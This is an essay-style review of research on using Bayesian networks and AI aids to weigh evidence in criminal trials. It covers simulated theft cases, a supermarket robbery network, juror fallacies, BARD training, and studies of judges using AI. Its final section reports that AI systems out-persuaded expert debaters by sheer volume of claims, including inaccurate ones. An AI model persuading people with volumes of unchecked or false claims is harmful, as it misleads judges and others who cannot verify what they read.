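A distance of 0.025 corresponds to an error of about two percentage points on each of two outcomes, so three of the networks did very well on evidence that could really occur. Drawing the arrows by hand from a written story lost almost no accuracy, which is encouraging for the use of language models, since they would also work from written accounts. But the probabilities came from the simulation itself, so the test mainly assessed the diagram.

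The other six combinations can't occur. For example, no camera can record the theft while the owner still has the object. A good network should give no answer for them. Three of the networks gave answers for two of the six, and in one case both of the algorithm's networks made theft highly probable. Only the hand-drawn network with rounded numbers gave no answer for any of the six, because rounding had turned some tiny probabilities into zeros. A lawyer could test a drafted network the same way, by entering two facts that can't both be true.

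Rounding is more dangerous than this result suggests. If we round the eight numbers in the assault case the same way, the false-match rate becomes 0, the probability of leaving blood on an innocent visit falls from 5% to 1%, and the probability that the defendant did it rises from 45% to 80%. Forensic evidence often depends on small probabilities, and a model that expresses them in phrases like "very unlikely" would blur the differences between them.

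A perfect network can also leave real doubt. When the psychological report was positive and the object was gone, but no camera had recorded a theft, the object had been stolen in about 90% of runs and lost by accident in the other 10%. Raising the 90% would have required more evidence, because the network was already perfect.

The same approach can test ways of setting a network's prior probability of guilt. In *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*, Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues simulated 1,000 thefts among 200 people walking between shops. For each theft, they calculated the probability of guilt for the thief and for the innocent person nearest the crime, and counted a probability above 95% as a conviction.

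With the opportunity prior, the network convicted the thief in 489 runs and the innocent bystander in two. With a fixed prior of 1 in 100, it convicted no innocent people, but it convicted the thief only in the 13 runs where someone had caught him in the act. A drafting model's choice of prior therefore affects whether the network is more likely to convict an innocent person or miss a guilty one. The opportunity prior relied on the researchers knowing where all 200 people were at every moment, which no court knows.

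*Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of modelling competing stories. The methods worked well when the network contained every story that could be true, but some gave probabilities that differed from the truth when a possible story was missing.

One reason this can happen is that a network may leave out a possible explanation. Suppose theft has a probability of 40%, accidental loss 20% and an unlisted explanation 40%. A network that forces the two listed stories to add up to 100% will put theft at 67%. A method that defined each story as a combination of events did well in both situations, which is a good reason to build it into any drafting system.

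People or algorithms drafted the networks in these studies. Nobody has yet reported giving a language model a written description of the square and scoring its draft against the 10,000 runs. Such a test would take little effort, and researchers could change the rules of the simulation so that the model couldn't have memorised the answer. A bad score would be a strong reason not to use the model on real robberies, but a good score would not show that it understands them, because their participants follow no programmed rules.

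### Checking a network of a real case

Van Leeuwen and Hampson each modelled the verdict in the supermarket robbery separately, then built a joint network with 51 statements and 67 arrows and agreed on its probabilities. They used this network to try three checks for real cases.

First they calculated the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence alone and checked whether it looked right. The evidence about the gun had a ratio of 1, so it had no effect, although the prosecution had pointed to similarities between the defendant's gun and the robber's. A witness's report that the robber had a neck tattoo, which the defendant does not have, had a ratio of 0.96, so it barely counted in his favour. The strongest evidence, with a ratio of 141, was the testimony of a shop witness who at first recognised only the robber's accent, and identified him as her former partner after learning who the defendant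 was.

They then added the evidence in the order it had emerged. The probability of guilt started at 1 in 10,000, reached 94% after the prosecution's other evidence and fell to 78% after the defence's. The witness's identification then raised it to 99.8%, using a ratio of 141 that the network's makers thought far too high. With a ratio of 2, the probability would have ended at about 88%, below a 95% threshold.

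This check also showed that the network handled dependence correctly. The make of the car raised the probability of guilt from 73% to 87%. Two further pieces of evidence about the car, with individual likelihood ratios of 12 and 14, raised it only to 89%. Treating them as independent and multiplying in both ratios would have given 99.9%.

Finally, they calculated the probability of guilt for all 65,536 combinations of 16 pieces of evidence. In some combinations, 13 pieces favoured the prosecution and guilt was still only 20% probable. In others, six pieces were enough to keep the probability of guilt above 50% whatever the rest showed. The modellers thought it was wrong that one of these sets of six would outweigh both a car that did not match and an uncontradicted witness who saw a tattoo.

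All three checks compare the network with the modellers' intuition. When the two disagreed, van Leeuwen and Hampson sided with their intuition, though they acknowledge that it might have been wrong. The checks can find where a person and a network disagree, but someone then has to work out which is wrong.

A language model that drafted the network should not also judge what looks right. The two parties, whose intuitions differ in useful ways, could do that instead.

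### A diagram that nobody checks

The main objection to having models draft networks is that a plausible diagram nobody checks is worse than none. A judge who receives a neat diagram with a probability of 99.8% at the end may think that somebody has already weighed the evidence, which she would not assume if she had only the file. If checking the draft properly takes as long as drawing it, the model saves no time, and a busy court will be tempted to skip the check. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that models should not decide such questions at all.

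Supporters can reply that the defence can at least inspect a network. If the network gives an identification a likelihood ratio of 141, the defence can ask why, change it to 2 and show the judge the result. It has no such way to test a chatbot's statement that the evidence strongly suggests guilt.

I find the reply convincing only where somebody has the means and the motive to inspect the network.

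The defence usually has a motive to inspect a drafted network, but a defendant who has no lawyer, or whose lawyer has no budget for an expert, lacks the means. When a judge drafts a network privately, neither side can inspect it.

The parties would need the working file, with its tables and the source of each fact, because reading the diagram is also not enough to find a network's faults. Van Leeuwen and Hampson carefully built their network themselves from a published verdict, but found its faults with the gun, the tattoo and the witness only by running it.

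Smit and colleagues needed only seven statements for the disputed sounds on the emergency call, and a lawyer could check a draft of that size line by line. A language model can draft a network of 51 statements just as easily, but it doesn't make that network any easier to check.

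## Whether judges and jurors reason better with an aid

A network small enough for a lawyer to check may still not help judges and jurors. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1980s on how people weigh evidence, first with single statistics, later with networks, and recently with AI advice.

### A hair in a ski mask

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave 144 American students a written case. A man in a ski mask had robbed a liquor store. The police caught a suspect nearby who matched the clerk's description of the robber's height, weight and clothing, and found the mask and the money in a bin. The students estimated the probability that the suspect was guilty, then estimated it again after reading that an expert could not distinguish his hair from a hair inside the mask.

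Half of the participants read that there was only a 2% chance that the suspect's hair would match if he were innocent. The other half read that 2% of people would match, which is about 20,000 in a city of a million. The two statements give the same statistic, but they led to different errors.

| Second estimate | "2% chance if innocent" | "20,000 people in the city" |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 98% (prosecutor's fallacy) | 16 | 3 |
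| Same as the first estimate (defence fallacy) | 6 | 12 |
| Neither | 50 | 57 |

About three-quarters of the students committed neither fallacy, but that group included anyone who raised the estimate to less than 98%. Most students gave the match less weight than Bayes's rule requires.

The harm each fallacy does depends on the other evidence. A student whose first estimate was 25% should have moved to about 94%, so answering 98% is a small mistake and staying at 25% is a large one. A student who started at 1% should have moved to about 34%, so answering 98% is badly wrong. The prosecutor's fallacy is therefore most dangerous in cases like John Puckett's, where little besides the match pointed to the defendant.

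In a second experiment, students read two fallacious arguments about what such a statistic meant. Most missed the error in at least one, and their estimates followed the faulty reasoning. A juror who reads a transposed conditional in an AI aid's summary is in much the same position.

Forensic scientists often prefer likelihood ratios, or verbal equivalents, because these formats don't directly address guilt. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested these formats and random match probabilities on 541 people recruited online, who read about a DNA comparison and a shoe print. Participants' verdicts reflected the strength of the DNA evidence in every format. For the shoe print, which was weaker evidence, verdicts reflected its strength only when the expert gave a random match probability. Likelihood ratios and their verbal equivalents, though more logical,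 were therefore no easier to use for the DNA evidence and harder to use for the shoe print.

Jan de Keijser and Henk Elffers reported in 2012 that Dutch judges and defence lawyers often misread the conclusions of forensic reports and overestimated how well they understood them. Judges are supposed to protect jurors from unsound expert testimony but may not recognise it themselves, as Hans and Saks (2018) point out in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*.

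### Training people to build networks

Warning people about an error may not be enough, as Shengelia and Lagnado found with the case of the injured baby. Building a network might work better, because the software updates the probabilities.

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes an online platform that teaches beginners to build Bayesian networks. Lagnado is a co-author, and an American intelligence research agency paid for the work. Users list the relevant statements, draw the arrows, fill in the probabilities, try out different evidence and write a report. Group members work alone on each step before seeing one another's attempts, usually under pseudonyms, so that the most confident member doesn't set the answer.

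One of the training problems concerns Sam, a swimmer who tests positive for a banned drug. About 1% of swimmers take such drugs, and the test is positive for 95% of those who do and 2% of those who don't. After one positive sample, the probability that Sam cheated is about 32%. A second positive sample raises it to 96%. Sam's doctor then confirms that she was taking a rare but permitted medicine that can trigger the test, and the probability falls to 49%. The medicine could have caused both results, so the second sample was weaker evidence of cheating than it first appeared.

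In the first BARD experiment, 29 people used the software alone, while 30 others had general training in good reasoning and ordinary office programs. They worked on three problems, each designed to tempt them into a fallacy. One was the "zero-sum" fallacy, in which people dismiss a finding because it doesn't favour one explanation over another. If three explanations are equally probable, and a finding is certain under the first two and impossible under the third, the finding raises the probability of each of the first two from 33% to 50%, but people tend to ignore it. Raters who did not know which reports came from BARD users gave those reports substantially higher scores, both overall and on the numerical questions.

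The second experiment lasted five weeks and compared groups of up to eight people using BARD with individuals using online documents and the best available pen-and-paper methods. The groups did better on all three problems. But groups often do better than individuals anyway, and Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the effect of the software from that of working together. People also dropped out at different rates: 145 of the 198 who began in groups finished, but only 23 of the 44 who began alone.

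The problems in these experiments had correct answers because the text supplied the facts needed to work them out. The results are good evidence that software helps people draw the right conclusion from agreed numbers, but they don't show that it helps anyone estimate those numbers. Whole-case networks ran into difficulty with such estimates, for example how likely a cut hand is to leave blood in a hall. The full training takes about four hours, which is realistic for judges. For an English jury, the ruling in the second Adams appeal would be an obstacle.

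### What counts as a better verdict

The BARD raters had a marking scheme, but for most real trials nobody knows the right answer. Researchers have therefore used several substitutes.

Agreement with the original verdict is the simplest measure of reasoning and the least informative. In UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as jurors in a case based on a real robbery prosecution and acquitted a teenager whom the real judge had found guilty. The judge or the models may have been wrong, and the disagreement doesn't show which.

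Another measure is whether a decision follows the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy influenced the judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that, in a dispute where one state capped damages and another did not, a model reached the legally correct result every time and judges 52% of the time. Both problems supplied the facts, so success on them is weak evidence of skill at deciding whom to believe.

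For questions of fact, the best test uses events such as staged crimes, where the researchers know what happened. Even then, a single accuracy score can mislead. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 defendants are guilty and that an aid makes fact-finders more willing to convict. The figures below are invented.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants convicted | 560 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
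| Innocent defendants convicted | 20 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Correct verdicts | 740 | 810 |
| Total cost, if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal | 440 | 460 |

The aid raises accuracy from 74% to 81%, but it also increases wrongful convictions by 50%, and the mistakes do more harm in total. An experiment on an AI aid should therefore report wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately.

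### AI advice on witnesses

Researchers can check whether judgements about witnesses are correct when they know what each witness really saw or did. Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues (2025), in *AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness lineup identifications*, report that people were better at judging whether an eyewitness had picked the right person from a line-up when they had help from AI.

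People tend to trust a confident witness less if she explains her identification by citing a feature ("I remember his eyes") than if she simply says she recognises the person. Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony* describes a related experiment in which 1,010 people rated such identifications. AI help eliminated the bias, but only among those who considered the AI very useful. Kelso's *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* also reports that the effect depended on how useful people found the AI. An aid can therefore work on average without helping a sceptical juror.

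People made poor use of a lie detector's verdicts in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). The study showed 373 people true and false personal accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident, with verdicts from a fictitious detector. The detector was right 54% of the time for half of the participants and 89% of the time for the other half. Participants followed the more accurate detector more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they strayed from it, especially when it accused someone of lying. Their adjustments either made the detector's results worse or didn't improve them.

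Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies, which is usually no better than chance, and suggest that people are also reluctant to call a stranger a liar. Reluctance to accept an accusation did not help people tell the detector's right accusations from its wrong ones, though some of it is healthy in a criminal trial.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found that education experts made the opposite mistake when asked to correct deliberately wrong marks on student work. When a mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if the original was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a person's. For marks that were too lenient, the label made no clear difference. If judges behave like these experts, they will correct an AI aid least when it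 is too harsh. But marking student work is very different from judging guilt, and the two studies differ in too many ways to explain why one group resisted harsh AI verdicts and the other corrected them too little.

Many people think a judge should form her own view before looking at the AI's, and BARD has a similar rule for groups. This makes sense because it is hard to think of a different answer after reading one. But someone who has already committed to an answer may ignore good advice. In one experiment on predicting reoffending, people changed their predictions after AI advice in only 7% of cases.

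None of the experiments described here compared the two orders on a question of fact in a trial. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, a registered plan for an experiment, comes closer to addressing the problem of habit. Participants will answer, see the AI's advice and then have the chance to revise. The experiment will compare people who have already worked with the AI on two cases with people who have not.

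There is clearer evidence that choosing to see the advice matters. In an earlier lie-detection experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, people who asked for the software's prediction were more likely to follow its accusations than people who received it automatically. A judge who decides to consult a chatbot is in a similar position to the people who asked.

There is little evidence that explanations improve decisions. Loconte and colleagues note that transparent methods tend to make people more willing to accept AI advice, but this helps only when the advice is right. BARD generates English explanations of its networks, but Nicholson and colleagues had not tested whether these improved people's answers. A useful test would give people right and wrong advice, each with and without an explanation, and check whether the explanation helps them reject the wrong advice.

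### Jury trials

The largest experiments with mock jurors and AI concern sentencing rather than guilt. In Japan, members of the public decide both with professional judges. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, ran two online experiments with 1,735 and 1,731 Japanese participants. Each participant read about a killing within a family, then learned that an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, or the reverse. Participants did not defer to either more than the other.

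Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data from the 787 and 860 people who passed the attention checks in the two experiments. Mitigating facts, such as years of violence by the dead husband, changed the sentences more than swapping the labels "judge" and "AI" did. The effect of the labels was too small to matter in the first experiment, and the second was inconclusive. This is reassuring about the influence of the label "AI", but the advice was a single sentence and no AI had analysed the case. A detailed and fluent argument about the evidence might have had more influence.

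Xie also reanalysed an experiment in which 275 mock jurors discussed an alleged sexual assault with two computer-controlled jurors, who brought up false details. The false details that favoured the prosecution had a clearer effect on what participants remembered as trial evidence than on their views of the case. If an AI summary contained an invented detail, jurors might similarly come to believe they had heard it from a witness.

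None of these experiments gave jurors an AI aid's assessment of disputed evidence and compared their verdicts with a known truth. They also measured individuals' answers, while real jurors deliberate until enough of them agree. Discussion might help jurors notice an aid's mistake, or one confident juror might persuade the others to accept it. Researchers can't easily study this in real juries in England, where the law generally forbids asking jurors about their deliberations, so nobody knows how the jurors at Adams's retrial used their calculators.

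### Trials without a jury

There are field experiments with judges, though most of the evidence concerns predictions. American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often see a score that estimates the risk that he will miss court or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research, including the first randomised trial with real judges, which covered 1,891 cases. The judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of error about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it.

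In this trial the score alone was wrong more often than the judges and recommended cash bail too often, so by overriding it the judges may have avoided its mistakes rather than ignored good advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the wider research that judges rely on the scores too much, and in one study the scores' influence shrank over time.

The averages hide differences between judges. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. An aid for weighing evidence would probably also help some judges and hinder others. But a risk score is a number calculated from a short list of factors, so judges may respond differently to a language model that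 gives arguments for its conclusion.

An AI assistant helped law students check documents in an experiment on default judgments. A court may give a default judgment when the defendant never responds to a claim, so nobody points out the flaws in the claimant's papers. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes how researchers labelled the defects in 200 Californian debt cases and built an assistant that recommends a decision and cites the relevant documents. Students who used it to review requests for default judgments were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it.

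But law students may be poor substitutes for judges. In the war crimes appeal, sympathy influenced the judges but not the students. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that only realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, are likely to show how judges decide. Finding a missing document is also much easier to check than deciding which of two witnesses is honest.

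In the largest experiment with judges, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 judges in Pakistan into three groups. One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology, and the third got only the general course. Judges with the specific training logged in 56 times on average and sent 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for those who got JudgeGPT and the general course (Telkom University, *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT*, 2026). The specific training also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where mistakes are harder to catch.

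A district with a typical share of trained judges resolved about 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the writing did not seem to decline. When GPT-5-mini compared the quality of judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training, it rated the later one better 59% of the time. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers reviewed 90 of these comparisons and agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

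These measure productivity and writing well, but not whether the judges found the right facts. The trained judges' opinions contained more text that looked AI-generated, which an AI grader might favour. A better-written judgment might also discourage an appeal even when its account of the evidence is wrong.

Public acceptance is also a poor guide to accuracy. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered machine decisions less fair than human ones, but the gap could disappear when a human consulted an algorithm and kept the final say. Courts may therefore find such procedures easy to defend, whether or not the human catches the algorithm's errors.

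### When the AI argues a case

A judge who discusses a case with a chatbot may receive arguments as well as information. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people in Britain discussed a political issue by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further.

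The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Across all conditions, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

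Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may respond differently in face-to-face settings such as courtrooms. An advocate has to speak at human speed, so a closing speech written by AI would lose the advantage that mattered most in the experiment. Opposing counsel can also answer each claim, and the judge can stop an advocate from making unsupported claims. The participants had nobody to contradict their partner, and they were giving opinions on policy rather than deciding from evidence what had happened.

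A judge alone in her office with a chatbot is much closer to the experiment. She reads text, the system can produce far more of it than she can check, and neither party is there to object. It helps her that a court would ask its aid to inform, while the researchers told the AI to persuade. But a system that has reached the wrong conclusion may list many claims in support of it even without being told to persuade.

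Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect a trial, because the verdict comes before the effect has worn off.

Opposing arguments may offer some protection. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two AI debaters argued for opposite statements before a judge over three rounds, and the debate helped human judges correct their judgements. A court could copy this by having its aid write a short case for each side, with a source for every claim, and sending both cases to the parties. The defence could then say whether the case written for it was the one it wanted to make.
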